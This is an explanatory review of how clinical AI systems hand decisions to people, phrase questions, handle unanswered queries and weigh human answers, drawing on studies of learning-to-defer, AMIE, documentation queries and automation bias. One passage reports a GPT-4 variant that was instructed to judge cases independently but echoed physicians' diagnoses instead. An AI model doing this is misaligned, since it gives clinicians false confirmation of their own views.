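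Sometimes a system can ask for that judgement too. The bleeding man could say how much he minds a night in hospital, and the system could weigh admission accordingly. Asking works less well when people disagree about what the treatment is for. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026), a clinician from a neurological intensive care unit explains that preserving brain function can take precedence over the blood pressure targets in a sepsis protocol. A program built to meet those targets should hand the case over, because it could ask for more facts about the patient and still pursue the wrong goal.

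Other cases need a person because someone has to act as well as decide. Software can't put a breathing tube into a patient or talk with a family about whether to stop treatment. The doctor who does these things will learn more along the way and may change her mind, so a decision the software made beforehand from her answers would soon be out of date.

### Choosing who gets which information

When a system hands over, it can also choose the person and what that person sees. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, treat these as one choice. Their system considers every pair of an expert and an information source, including the option of no extra information. For each pair, it adds the expected loss from errors to the fees for the expert and the source. It picks the pair with the lowest total before seeing what the source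 contains.

In an invented example, a trainee or a radiologist could read a chest X-ray, and the hospital could retrieve an earlier X-ray for comparison. The penalty is 0.02 for a reading by the trainee, 0.10 for a reading by the radiologist and 0.05 for retrieving the earlier X-ray.

| Pair | Expected loss from errors | Fees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee alone | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Trainee with earlier X-ray | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
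| Radiologist alone | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Radiologist with earlier X-ray | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The earlier X-ray is worth retrieving for the trainee, whose expected loss falls by 0.18, but not for the radiologist, whose loss falls by only 0.02. A system that chose the reader before considering the earlier X-ray would pick the radiologist and miss the combination with the lowest total loss, the trainee with the earlier X-ray.

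The method doesn't need every source for every training case. If staff obtain one of four sources at random for each case, the training can count each result four times to make up for the missing ones. A hospital could do the same in a trial period by asking each patient one of four questions at random. The team tested the method on fact-checking and fraud detection, with computer models as the experts, but nobody has yet tried it with clinicians. In those tests it had the lowest average loss at every fee, though often by a small margin, such as 0.576 against 0.584.

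*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses a person who receives AI advice and then decides what else to find out, at some cost. The advice can make the final decision worse, because it changes what the person looks for next. A low risk score, for example, might lead a doctor to skip a test that would have shown the score was wrong.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, tested a system that decides when to show people an AI's suggestion. It estimates how often people would be wrong with and without the suggestion, and shows it where the expected improvement is largest. On a task of spotting fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time without suggestions and 76% with a suggestion on every email. When the system showed suggestions on at most 30% of emails, accuracy rose to about 81%. Showing suggestions on the emails where the model was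 most uncertain never beat showing none, because a suggestion doesn't necessarily help on a hard case.

They then ran two experiments with 545 people, some of whom decided for themselves when to see a suggestion. On blurry photographs, people were right 80% of the time when the system decided when to show suggestions and 77% when they decided themselves. On emails, accuracy did not differ significantly. People followed 96% of the email suggestions they requested, but 85% of those the system showed unasked.

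## How to put the question to the user

A question worth asking may still get no useful answer. The nurse who receives it may not know, or the wording may lead a doctor to click "yes" when she means no. Designers therefore have to choose whom the system asks, when it asks, how it words the question, which answers it accepts and what it does if nobody answers.

### Whom to ask

If only a person has the missing fact, the system has to find out which person. *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (Cohen, Shah and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) measures how often that person is the clinician. The team studied software that records a visit and uses a language model to draft the medical note from the transcript. They compared drafts from 3,000 primary-care visits at US hospitals with the finished notes, and had a language model classify why each fact was missing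 from the draft.

| Why the draft lacked the fact | Share of missing facts | Who or what could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| It was only in the patient's chart, such as a dose or past illness | 32.9% | The record |
| The clinician saw, felt or measured it but never said it aloud | 32.0% | The clinician |
| Someone said it, but the model left it out | 14.9% | The transcript |
| The speakers only implied it | 11.2% | The clinician |
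| The clinician used an everyday word, such as "labs" | 2.6% | The clinician |
| The speech software misheard it | 0.8% | The clinician |
| Other | 5.6% | Varies |

A short reply from the clinician could supply about 47% of the missing facts. For example, a doctor who has listened to a patient's chest can report in one word that it was clear. The percentage is rough because nobody checked the model's classifications and the finished notes contained history copied from the chart.

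Different staff can also answer different questions. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), the sepsis program at Johns Hopkins, has one page with separate sections for the nurse's assessment, the evaluation by a doctor or other provider, and treatment. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, everyone can see all three, but what each person can do there depends on their role. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* describes a children's sepsis system that alerts the nurse, who then informs the doctor. The doctor therefore doesn't hear about the alert until the nurse has time to pass it on.

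### When to ask

In American hospitals, documentation specialists read the doctor's note after the visit and send a query if a diagnosis or its severity is unclear, partly so that the hospital can bill correctly. By then the doctor may have seen many other patients and may have to reopen the chart to answer. Cohen and colleagues cite rule-based tools that show doctors ready-made prompts in real time and cut these later queries by 50% to 60%. The doctors still had to deal with the prompts, so their total work probably fell by less than that.

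A question can interrupt the user or wait until the user looks for it. *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* describes a sepsis alert at the Mayo Clinic that appears only as a yellow icon on the patient display. It stays for at least six hours unless staff complete the recommended treatment or turn it off. An icon like this does not interrupt other work, but a busy doctor can miss it, and people may stop noticing it after hours on screen. Staff can also turn the icon on when they suspect sepsis that the software has not detected, so they can volunteer information without waiting for a question.

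Whether the system interrupts the user or waits should depend on how soon the answer stops being useful. Interrupting is justified to ask about allergies before a first dose, but the system can wait until the end of the clinic to ask which knee a patient injured if it needs the answer only for a billing code.

Hospital staff already ignore many of the messages they receive. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model in 2023, and attributes this to alert fatigue and workload as well as the model's mistakes. If staff answered the question about blood thinners just as rarely, it would be worth about £36 per patient instead of the £280 calculated earlier.

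### Wording the question

Suppose the software that scores the bleeding man shows his nurse this compulsory question:

> Medication history reviewed? Yes / No

The nurse can truthfully answer "yes" after reading a medication list that leaves out his blood thinner. Even if she knows about the drug, the form gives her nowhere to report it and no hint that it matters. A better version would be:

> Does he take a blood thinner, such as warfarin or apixaban? His score means he can go home, but if he takes one, a doctor should review him first.
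>
> Yes (which one?) / No / Not known

If she chooses "yes" and enters apixaban, the screen should show "Advice changed from 'can go home' to 'doctor to review' because he takes apixaban."

The new question names the fact, so the software can use the answer. The examples help a nurse reading the label on a tablet bottle, and would help a patient who knows the name of his tablet but not what it does.

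It also explains what depends on the answer. The nurse can see that a wrong "no" could send a man home when he should stay, so she has a reason to check his tablets instead of relying on his memory. The drawback is that someone who badly needs the bed can also see which answer would free it. But without the explanation, she couldn't tell this question from a routine one.

TREWS gives clinicians some of this explanation by listing the measurements behind an alert and starring the most important ones. To choose which to star, the software replaces each value with the population average and calculates how much the patient's predicted risk changes. A doctor who knows that a starred reading came from a faulty sensor can take that into account. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 57 emergency and intensive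 care clinicians, 79% of whom agreed that understanding an AI's output increases their trust in it. The survey did not test whether explanations lead to better answers.

The answer "not known" lets the nurse be honest, and "no" then means that she has checked. The message about the changed advice also lets her catch a mistake. If she pressed "yes" by accident, she would notice that the man was no longer due to go home.

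The wording should also avoid negatives. The Qatari form has a field called "Sepsis Ruled Out", where doctors select "yes" if the child does not meet the criteria for confirmed or suspected sepsis and "no" if the child does. A hurried doctor who notices only the word "sepsis" could easily record the opposite of what she thinks. Asking "Does this child have confirmed or suspected sepsis?" would remove that risk.

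### Draft, ask, update

Cohen and colleagues also tested whether a language model could ask for the missing facts itself. Their method has three steps:

1. **Draft.** The model writes a note from the transcript.
2. **Ask.** The model compares the draft with the transcript and asks one question of at most 20 words about the most important gap. If it finds no gap worth asking about, it stops.
3. **Update.** The model receives an answer of at most five words and changes only the parts of the note that the answer affects.

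The model then repeats the second and third steps until it stops or reaches a limit of one, three or five questions. The team used the same method to choose diagnosis codes from ICD-10, the standard classification of diseases, and to list the tests and treatments a doctor had ordered.

Another copy of the language model answered the questions in place of a real clinician. It had the transcript and the facts in the finished note, or the list of billed diagnoses when the questions were about codes. It was always available to reply and had an exact record of what a clinician would have to remember, so the results are roughly the best this method could achieve with real staff.

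These are the results for the 3,000 real visits:

| Questions allowed | Note completeness | Accuracy of codes (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9% | 31.4 |
| 1 | 48.2% | 38.7 |
| 3 | 48.7% | 43.0 |
| 5 | 48.8% | 44.3 |
| Model given the reference answers | 97.4% | 88.2 |

Completeness is the share of facts in the finished note that also appear in the draft. F1 is a score from 0 to 100 that falls when the model misses a correct code or adds a wrong one.

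Allowing the model up to five questions made the notes only 1.9 percentage points more complete, partly because it rarely asked five. It asked 9,088 questions about notes in 9,000 runs (3,000 visits at each of the three question limits), or about one per run. Each question raised completeness by 1.6 points on average. The drafts lacked about 53% of the facts, and clinicians could have supplied about 47% of those, which would have raised completeness by roughly 25 points. At 1.6 points per question, that would have taken about 16 questions per visit.

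The model's instructions probably made it stop too soon. It had to stop once the draft adequately covered the transcript, and it could not assume that a finding existed unless the transcript or draft mentioned it. If a doctor listened to a patient's lungs without saying anything, a draft could cover the whole transcript and still omit what she heard. A clinical scribe the team interviewed gave "What was heard on lung auscultation?" as an example of a real query. A scribe can ask this without a cue in the transcript because doctors routinely listen to the lungs. A list of the usual examinations for each complaint might have let the model ask such questions too.

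The five-word limit on answers was another constraint. The model could ask a broad question if a whole section of the note was missing, but five words are too few to report a full physical examination. The simulated clinician's median answer was four words long, so most answers were already close to the limit.

Questions improved the codes more than they improved the notes, partly because of how the team scored each. Most visits have only a few codes, so adding or removing one changes F1 by about 10 points, whereas adding a fact to a note raises its completeness by only 1 to 5 points.

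The team also tested the method on public sets of practice consultations after damaging about 20% of each transcript. In one version, they replaced explicit facts with phrases such as "same as last time". With up to five questions, completeness on the larger set rose from 67.7% to 74.0%, but only from 87.3% to 87.4% on the undamaged transcripts. For lists of medical orders, the score on undamaged transcripts fell slightly, from 70.5 to 69.1, so asking questions can make the output worse when little is missing.

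### Why some questions made the output worse

Across notes and codes, the model asked 21,309 questions about the real visits. For 1,834 of them (9%), the output was worse after the update than before.

In one of the practice consultations, for example, the model asked for a patient's dose of Norvasc, a blood pressure drug, and the simulated clinician had no information about it. The model rewrote the note anyway, and its completeness fell from 63.9% to 61.1%. Each rewrite can drop or change correct facts, even when there is nothing new to add.

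Cohen and colleagues had a language model sort the 1,834 failures by what was wrong with the question and with the answer. In 39%, the question was about something the draft or transcript had already settled. In another 23%, it called for more detail than the visit supported, and in 14% it was an attempt to turn non-clinical circumstances into a diagnosis. The most common problem with the answers was that they added nothing new but still led to a rewrite (40%). In 32%, the simulated clinician supplied a detail that was not in the source, such as a dose or the side of the body.

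The team concludes from this that the system should not edit the draft when the answer contains no information, and should not ask again about facts already settled in the draft. Ordinary software could enforce most of the first rule by skipping the update whenever the user selects "not known". Highlighting every change would help with the remaining errors, because the clinician could see if a correct sentence had disappeared.

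Predicting which questions will help would be better still, but the study found only weak predictors. The best was the simulated clinician's confidence in the answer, which had a correlation of 0.164 with how much the output improved and so accounts for less than 3% of the variation. Even that may overstate its usefulness, because the simulated clinician gave full confidence to facts taken directly from the finished note or billed diagnoses, which the team also used to score the output. The system also gets the clinician's confidence only after asking, so confidence can help it decide whether to update the draft but not whether to interrupt her.

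Separate copies of one language model wrote the drafts, asked and answered the questions, and judged the results, so they may have shared blind spots. The study also did not measure how much of a doctor's time the questions would take.

### Fixed choices or free text

The simplest questions offer only fixed choices. They take seconds to answer, and the software can use the reply without interpreting it. Cohen and colleagues found that questions with a yes-or-no answer or a single fact, such as a drug's dose, produced nearly all the improvement in notes. Harder questions, such as which of three parts of a knee cartilage was torn, improved the codes further. A clinic that only wants fuller notes could therefore ask only easy questions, but it would need to ask doctors the harder ones too if it wanted precise codes.

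A question can suggest choices without restricting the user to them. In another practice consultation, the model asked whether a patient had injured a ligament, a meniscus, or a muscle or tendon, or had an unspecified sprain. The answer, "Medial collateral ligament sprain", named the exact ligament. With that detail, the model corrected the one wrong code of its two.

Fixed choices include only what the designer thought of in advance. The man who would miss the last ferry might see a list of reasons for staying in hospital, such as living alone or having no phone. If his reason is not on it, he may answer "none of these" and go home. His answer would look complete even though it leaves out his reason. *Safety-First Framework for AI-Enabled Anamnesis in Head and Neck Surgery* raises a broader concern that turning a patient's story into machine-readable data may lose some of its meaning.

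An open question such as "Is there any reason you couldn't get back here tonight?" could prompt the user to mention the ferry, even if the question's designer had never considered ferries. The question is still specific, because it checks the assumption behind the advice. But a person or a language model would have to interpret the reply, because the score could not.

Fixed choices are usually safer for drug names and doses, because a small misreading can matter and the designer can list most of the possible answers. The form needs room for free text where the designer cannot list them, as with obstacles to getting back to hospital.

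### A chatbot that takes the patient's history

The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a Google program, relies mainly on free text that patients type in their own words. It chooses each question based on the diagnoses it is considering and the information it still lacks. Before suggesting any diagnosis, it summarises what it has understood and asks the patient to correct any misunderstandings.

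*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with an urgent but non-emergency problem completed a chat up to five days before their appointment, and 98 went on to see a clinician. The clinician received the transcript and a summary.

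Eight weeks later, three doctors used each patient's chart to establish the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). It was among the first three for 75% and first for 56%. AMIE could not examine the patients or see their records, so it based its list only on what they typed.

The 90% figure is probably somewhat too high. For 52 patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, which was often just their clinician's conclusion. That clinician may have read AMIE's list first, which might have made them more likely to choose a diagnosis from it. AMIE also did well on the 46 patients whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, though its accuracy tended to be lower for them.

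When AMIE reached a wrong diagnosis, its list of possible diagnoses had started badly and did not improve with further questions, although its confidence still rose. In chats that ended with the right diagnosis, the list was often accurate from the first exchange and improved as the chat continued.

The chats also revealed errors in the clinic's records. AMIE was not supposed to see patients with pregnancy-related or mental health problems, and staff had screened for these using the recorded reason for each visit. Two patients still turned out to want to discuss one of these subjects, and the team ended their participation. A form built around the recorded reason might never have revealed what these patients wanted to discuss.

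A doctor watched every chat by screen-sharing and could stop it if the patient was at risk or in distress. No chat met the criteria for stopping, but the supervising doctors spoke up in three. In one, AMIE had described a past operation as in the future. The Lancet published a version of the study in October 2026, announced in Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, that version reports that a doctor later rated one chat "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed a possible cancer and the patient became anxious. The researchers conclude that the evidence does not yet support using such a system for unsupervised diagnosis.

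In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment. In the other 44, they found the material helpful for preparation 75% of the time and thought it might have changed what they did 57% of the time. Staff had to email the transcripts because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records. Some clinicians complained that the emails arrived outside their usual preparation time, so they had to review the same patient more than once.

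The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether AMIE saved time or improved care. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for it. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer and had to have English as their main language. They were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients, more than half of whom were over 60. The supervisors noticed that older people often took longer because they typed slowly and had long medication lists. Typing answers may therefore be hardest for the patients with the most to report about their medicines.

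*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* reports a randomised trial in China of PreA, a chatbot that took histories from patients before they saw a specialist. The analysis included 2,069 people. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who did not. PreA saved the specialist about 76 seconds per patient, while each patient spent about 3.5 minutes typing. That may be a good use of the patient's time if they would otherwise just be waiting. But PreA's reports also suggested diagnoses and tests, so its questions may not account for all the time saved.

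Long answers also give the clinician more to read, or the software more to summarise. *PCP-Bot* (Ananda Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated consultations with a voice chatbot, clinicians tended to rate summaries as less relevant when the patient had talked for longer. But they rated longer summaries as more useful, so shortening everything would not solve the problem. The summary needs to put the facts that affect the decision first and keep the patient's own words available for checking.

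### What to do without an answer

A system must not record silence as "no". If the home robot did this, it might not call for help for an unconscious person. A hospital would make the same mistake if nobody answered its question about blood thinners and it recorded that the bleeding man takes none.

When TREWS raises an alert, it asks the provider to confirm that the patient has sepsis, dismiss the alert, or pause it until more information is available. A doctor who is waiting for a lactate result can pause the alert instead of guessing. The pause should end at a defined point, such as when the result arrives. Otherwise, the alert could stay paused while the patient gets worse.

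Patients did better when clinicians evaluated TREWS alerts promptly, but *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* notes that the study was observational, so it cannot show the alerts caused the improvement. Doctors may answer faster on well-staffed wards, for example, where patients would do better anyway. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* suggests that TREWS has had better results than Epic's model partly because nurses and intensive care doctors helped design it. It acknowledges that the two systems also differ in their data, their definition of sepsis and the support they received from hospitals.

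Making a question compulsory ensures that it gets an answer, but the answer may be false. In the invented blood-thinner example, the total loss for 1,000 patients is 540 if everyone answers truthfully. Suppose the nurse cannot find out whether 300 of them, chosen at random, take the drug. If the form accepts only "yes" or "no" and she clicks "no" to get past it, 60 patients on the drug go home with the rest, and the loss rises to 678.

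With a "not known" option, the hospital would do best to admit those 300 patients, and the loss would be 648. It would also know which patients' tablets to check. Checking them all would bring the loss back to 540. At the earlier price for a needless admission, that would save £360 per patient checked, which would pay for a call to a pharmacy.

The system also needs a default for when no answer comes in time. Darla and colleagues showed mock alerts to 11 clinicians, and 10 preferred the opt-in version to the opt-out version. The two versions also differed in wording, which may have contributed to the preference. Opting in suits a change of treatment, because the doctor's own order stays in place if the message is missed. Opting in would be dangerous for a patient who needs help urgently and cannot ask for it.

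By default, the system should withhold the advice that the bleeding man can go home. The screen could show his score of 1 with the note "Blood thinner not checked" and leave the question open for the doctor who comes to discharge him.

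## How far to trust the answer, and who is responsible for the decision

The nurse reads the question about blood thinners and selects "no". The software needs a rule for how much weight to give her answer. If the man goes home and bleeds, his family will want to know whose decision it was.

### How an answer goes wrong

Her "no" may be wrong because she doesn't know and has picked the more likely option. She may have guessed from something the man said, such as that he takes a little pill for his heart. She may have misread the question and answered about the drugs he has had since he arrived. She may have noticed that the software has already marked him safe to go home, and assumed that somebody has checked. Or she may need the bed and choose whichever answer closes the prompt.

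The software receives the same "no" in every case. Careful wording and a "not known" option prevent some of these errors. The software can also ask how the nurse knows, with choices such as "read the label", "patient told me" and "medication list". This takes one more tap and lets the software treat a label as stronger evidence than the man's memory. It won't catch someone who clicks through both questions, but the response time might, because a nurse who answers half a second after the question appears has not gone to look at his tablets.

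### What people leave out

An answer can also be true but incomplete. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when people describe an illness to a language model. They gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios to treat as their own, each with symptoms, a medical history and some details of daily life. Three groups could each discuss the scenario with a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A fourth group used whatever they normally would, mostly an internet search. Everyone then named the conditions they thought relevant and chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

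Given the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, less often than the group without them. The people using the models chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the group without them.

Information went missing at two points. During the chats, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, about 26 percentage points lower than when they had the full scenario. Bean and colleagues attribute this partly to users omitting information the models needed. Results fell further when people left a correct suggestion out of their final answer. Better questions could help only with the losses caused by missing information.

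The team also read 30 of the chats closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. One user seems to have held details back on purpose, to test the model's suggestions against them. Others asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be.

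These people had every symptom in front of them in writing, so they are unlikely to have forgotten any. They probably couldn't tell which details mattered, and Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients for this reason. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully than a volunteer describes a stranger's, and newer models may ask better questions than these three from 2024. Even so, a system should treat an unmentioned symptom as an unanswered question rather than a "no".

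The study also casts doubt on tests with simulated patients. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. It also did well on different scenarios than they did. MediQ and MedClarify both relied on simulated patients, so their programs would probably get less complete answers in a clinic.

### Answers that repeat the system's view

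If a system shows its conclusion before asking for the user's opinion, the user may just repeat that conclusion. *Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who argued from research on aviation that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think through all the information they have.

The system then makes the error worse if it counts the repeated opinion as new evidence. Suppose a program puts the chance of pneumonia at 70%. A doctor who judges independently is four times as likely to say "yes" when a patient has pneumonia as when the patient does not, so her "yes" should raise the estimate to about 90%. If she says "yes" only because she saw the 70%, her answer adds no evidence, but the program will still raise its estimate to about 90%. The Wells score has the same weakness. If a program displayed "embolism likely" before asking the doctor whether embolism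 was the most likely diagnosis, three of the patient's points could come from the program's own output.

Experiments with faulty advice show how much a displayed conclusion can change people's judgements. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians in 13 US states written cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time.

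| AI prediction shown | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | Up 2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | Up 4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased model | Down 11.3 points |
| Deliberately biased model with explanations | Down 9.1 points |

The explanations were images highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model based its prediction on. They recovered so little of the lost accuracy that the difference could be due to chance. One biased model predicted pneumonia from signs of age such as bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The image explaining its prediction highlighted the collarbones and vertebrae, which are not relevant to pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though they also had the X-ray and laboratory results.

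Training does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

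*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the planted errors. The patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which nerve signals fail to reach the muscles properly. The suggestion was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis instead, and it cited an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never been given.

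Physicians given only accurate suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half the cases had flawed suggestions, so if performance on the others was unaffected, the gap on the flawed cases averaged about 28 points. No group worked without suggestions, so the gap combines the harm of wrong suggestions with the benefit of right ones. Jabbour and colleagues had an unaided baseline, so their figure is the better measure of harm.

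Experience gives some protection against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

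In all three experiments, where the researchers introduced errors, the advice was wrong in 30% to 50% of cases, a rate no hospital would accept from a working system. The results show how people respond to wrong advice, but not how often they would receive it.

### Asking before showing

None of these trials tested a query, but they give designers good reason to have the system ask for the user's judgement before showing its own, so that the user cannot copy it.

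The nurse's answer needs less protection from bias when it reports a fact she can check. The label on a bottle of tablets is the same whatever the score, so she can answer a question about it already knowing that the man is due to go home. If the question is whether she is worried about him, the software should hide the score until she has answered.

Giving an opinion before seeing the AI's recommendation may not improve the user's final decision. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker and colleagues asked physicians to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. One group saw the AI's recommendation from the start. The other classified each sound without it, then saw the recommendation and classified the sound again. Bihorac reports that the AI became less and less reliable during the experiment, and that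 recording a judgement first did not raise the 48 physicians' overall accuracy. But a system that asks for a judgement before showing its recommendation can use that judgement in its own calculation. The AI has not influenced that first judgement, even if the physician later changes her mind.

Asking users for their own analysis first can also delay good advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 US physicians work through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% better. The AI alone scored nearly 90%, so the analysis this group saw early was usually good advice.

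The AI also copied the physicians, although it was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering their opinions. Its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses in 14 of 29 sampled cases where it had seen the physician's list, compared with one of 29 matching cases where it had not. The AI's agreement may therefore only repeat the physician's own opinion, even if she finds it reassuring.

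An instruction in the prompt did not prevent this, but ordinary software could. It can run the model on the case alone, save the result, and only then give the model the physician's answer. It can then compare two independent opinions.

### Treating an answer as evidence

Even an independent answer can be wrong, so the software should use it to update a probability instead of recording it as fact. In the earlier example, one in five bleeding patients takes a blood thinner, and one in ten answers is wrong. The table shows how the probability that this man takes a blood thinner depends on what people have said.

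| Answers so far | Chance that he takes a blood thinner |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One "yes" | 69% |
| One "no" | 2.7% |
| "No" from two people with separate sources | 0.3% |
| One "yes" and one "no" | 20% |

Both people are equally reliable here, so conflicting answers cancel out and someone has to look at the tablets. Two matching answers are stronger evidence than one only if they come from separate sources. If the nurse and the pharmacist both read the same out-of-date medication list, the second "no" leaves the chance at 2.7%.

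The software can also compare the answer with other data. If the nurse says the patient isn't taking a blood thinner but the record contains a warfarin prescription from last month, the software should show her the prescription and ask again. It shouldn't silently choose between them, because the patient may have stopped taking the drug. Some checks can cast doubt on an answer but can't confirm it. For example, warfarin slows clotting in the standard test, so a slow result is a reason to question the nurse's answer. But apixaban may hardly affect that test, so a normal result doesn't confirm that the patient isn't taking a blood thinner.

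Weighting an answer by the person's past reliability is hard because a small number of checks gives only a rough estimate of it. If a pharmacist checks 20 of a nurse's answers and finds two wrong, the nurse's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between 1% and 32%. The software would do better to start from the ward's average error rate and move towards the nurse's own as more answers are checked.

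People also differ in how well they take measurements. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound and an AI assessed the images. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator, since each one chose the view, the pressure and the focus. Five patients are too few for a precise estimate, but the range shows that a system may need to check the quality of a measurement before relying on it.

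Whatever the software concludes, it should record the source with the answer. An entry such as "no blood thinner, according to patient, 14:10" lets the next doctor or program assess how far to trust the answer.

### Learning to correct a person's answers

The October 2026 method from Montreuil and colleagues for correcting experts' consistent errors works on numerical answers. The system first makes its own estimate. It then chooses whether to ask, whom to ask, and how it will correct that person's answer, all before the answer arrives. Its final estimate is

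final estimate = answer + correction(answer − system's own estimate)

The correction therefore depends on how far the person disagrees with the system. For example, the software estimates the man's risk of bleeding again at 20%, and a doctor estimates it at 50%. In her earlier cases, the best estimate was 60% of the way from the software's figure to hers, so the correction removes 40% of the 30-point gap and the final estimate is 38%. The version the team tested can also vary the percentage it removes with the size of the disagreement, so it could accept a doctor's small disagreements almost unchanged and discount her large ones.

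The system learns one correction for each person's answers and another from everyone's answers combined. It starts with an equal blend of the two and shifts towards whichever has worked better for that person. A new doctor's answers therefore get a sensible correction before she has much of a record, and the system keeps what it has learned about her while she is away.

The method requires that the true result of every case becomes known and that asking does not affect it. Both conditions are easier to meet for a fact than for a forecast. A pharmacy could confirm the next day whether the man takes a blood thinner, and asking him does not change whether he does. If a doctor forecasts bleeding and staff prevent it as a result, her forecast will look like a false alarm, and the system will learn to give her next one less weight.

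The method would also need adapting for yes-or-no answers, and nobody has tested it with clinicians. The "experts" in its tests were computer models and simulated sensors, which don't get tired or change how they answer when they learn that software is adjusting their answers.

### The dispute over "clinician in the loop"

A hospital could avoid some of these problems by having a doctor approve every output. In *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ article, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that this moves responsibility for the safety of AI from its developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on it as a failsafe.

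They give the example of an endocrinologist who judges a cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound to be harmless, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the tool's result, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If she overrules it, she has to document and justify her decision and reassure the patient. If the tool was right, the patient comes to harm and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay in treating the cancer. This arrangement works only if clinicians who are already short of time can look after patients and also reliably catch the errors of software whose workings they cannot see. The results from Jabbour and colleagues are strong evidence against this.

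In *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) write that a clinician can either check everything herself, which repeats much of the work the AI was supposed to save, or trust the AI and give up some control. They think developers often build the AI first and add the clinician at the end as a safety measure.

Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025), in *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'*, call a clinician in this position a "liability sink", by analogy with the heat sink that draws heat away from a component. In their project, British clinicians held simulated consultations with actors as patients, deciding whether to start insulin or advise a caesarean section with different kinds of AI support. The clinicians and actors all agreed that the clinician would be liable whatever happened. A court might decide otherwise, but the expectation of liability alone could lead the endocrinologist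 to order a biopsy she thinks unnecessary.

There is also a strong argument for letting a doctor who can see and talk to the patient overrule the system, and Habli and colleagues make it themselves despite their criticism. Zhu, Gou and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology*, argue that clinicians should keep their authority over AI and their power to override it. They note that radiotherapy planning software that outlines organs on a scan occasionally draws the outline in the wrong part of the body. A clinician who looks at the scan can see this at once.

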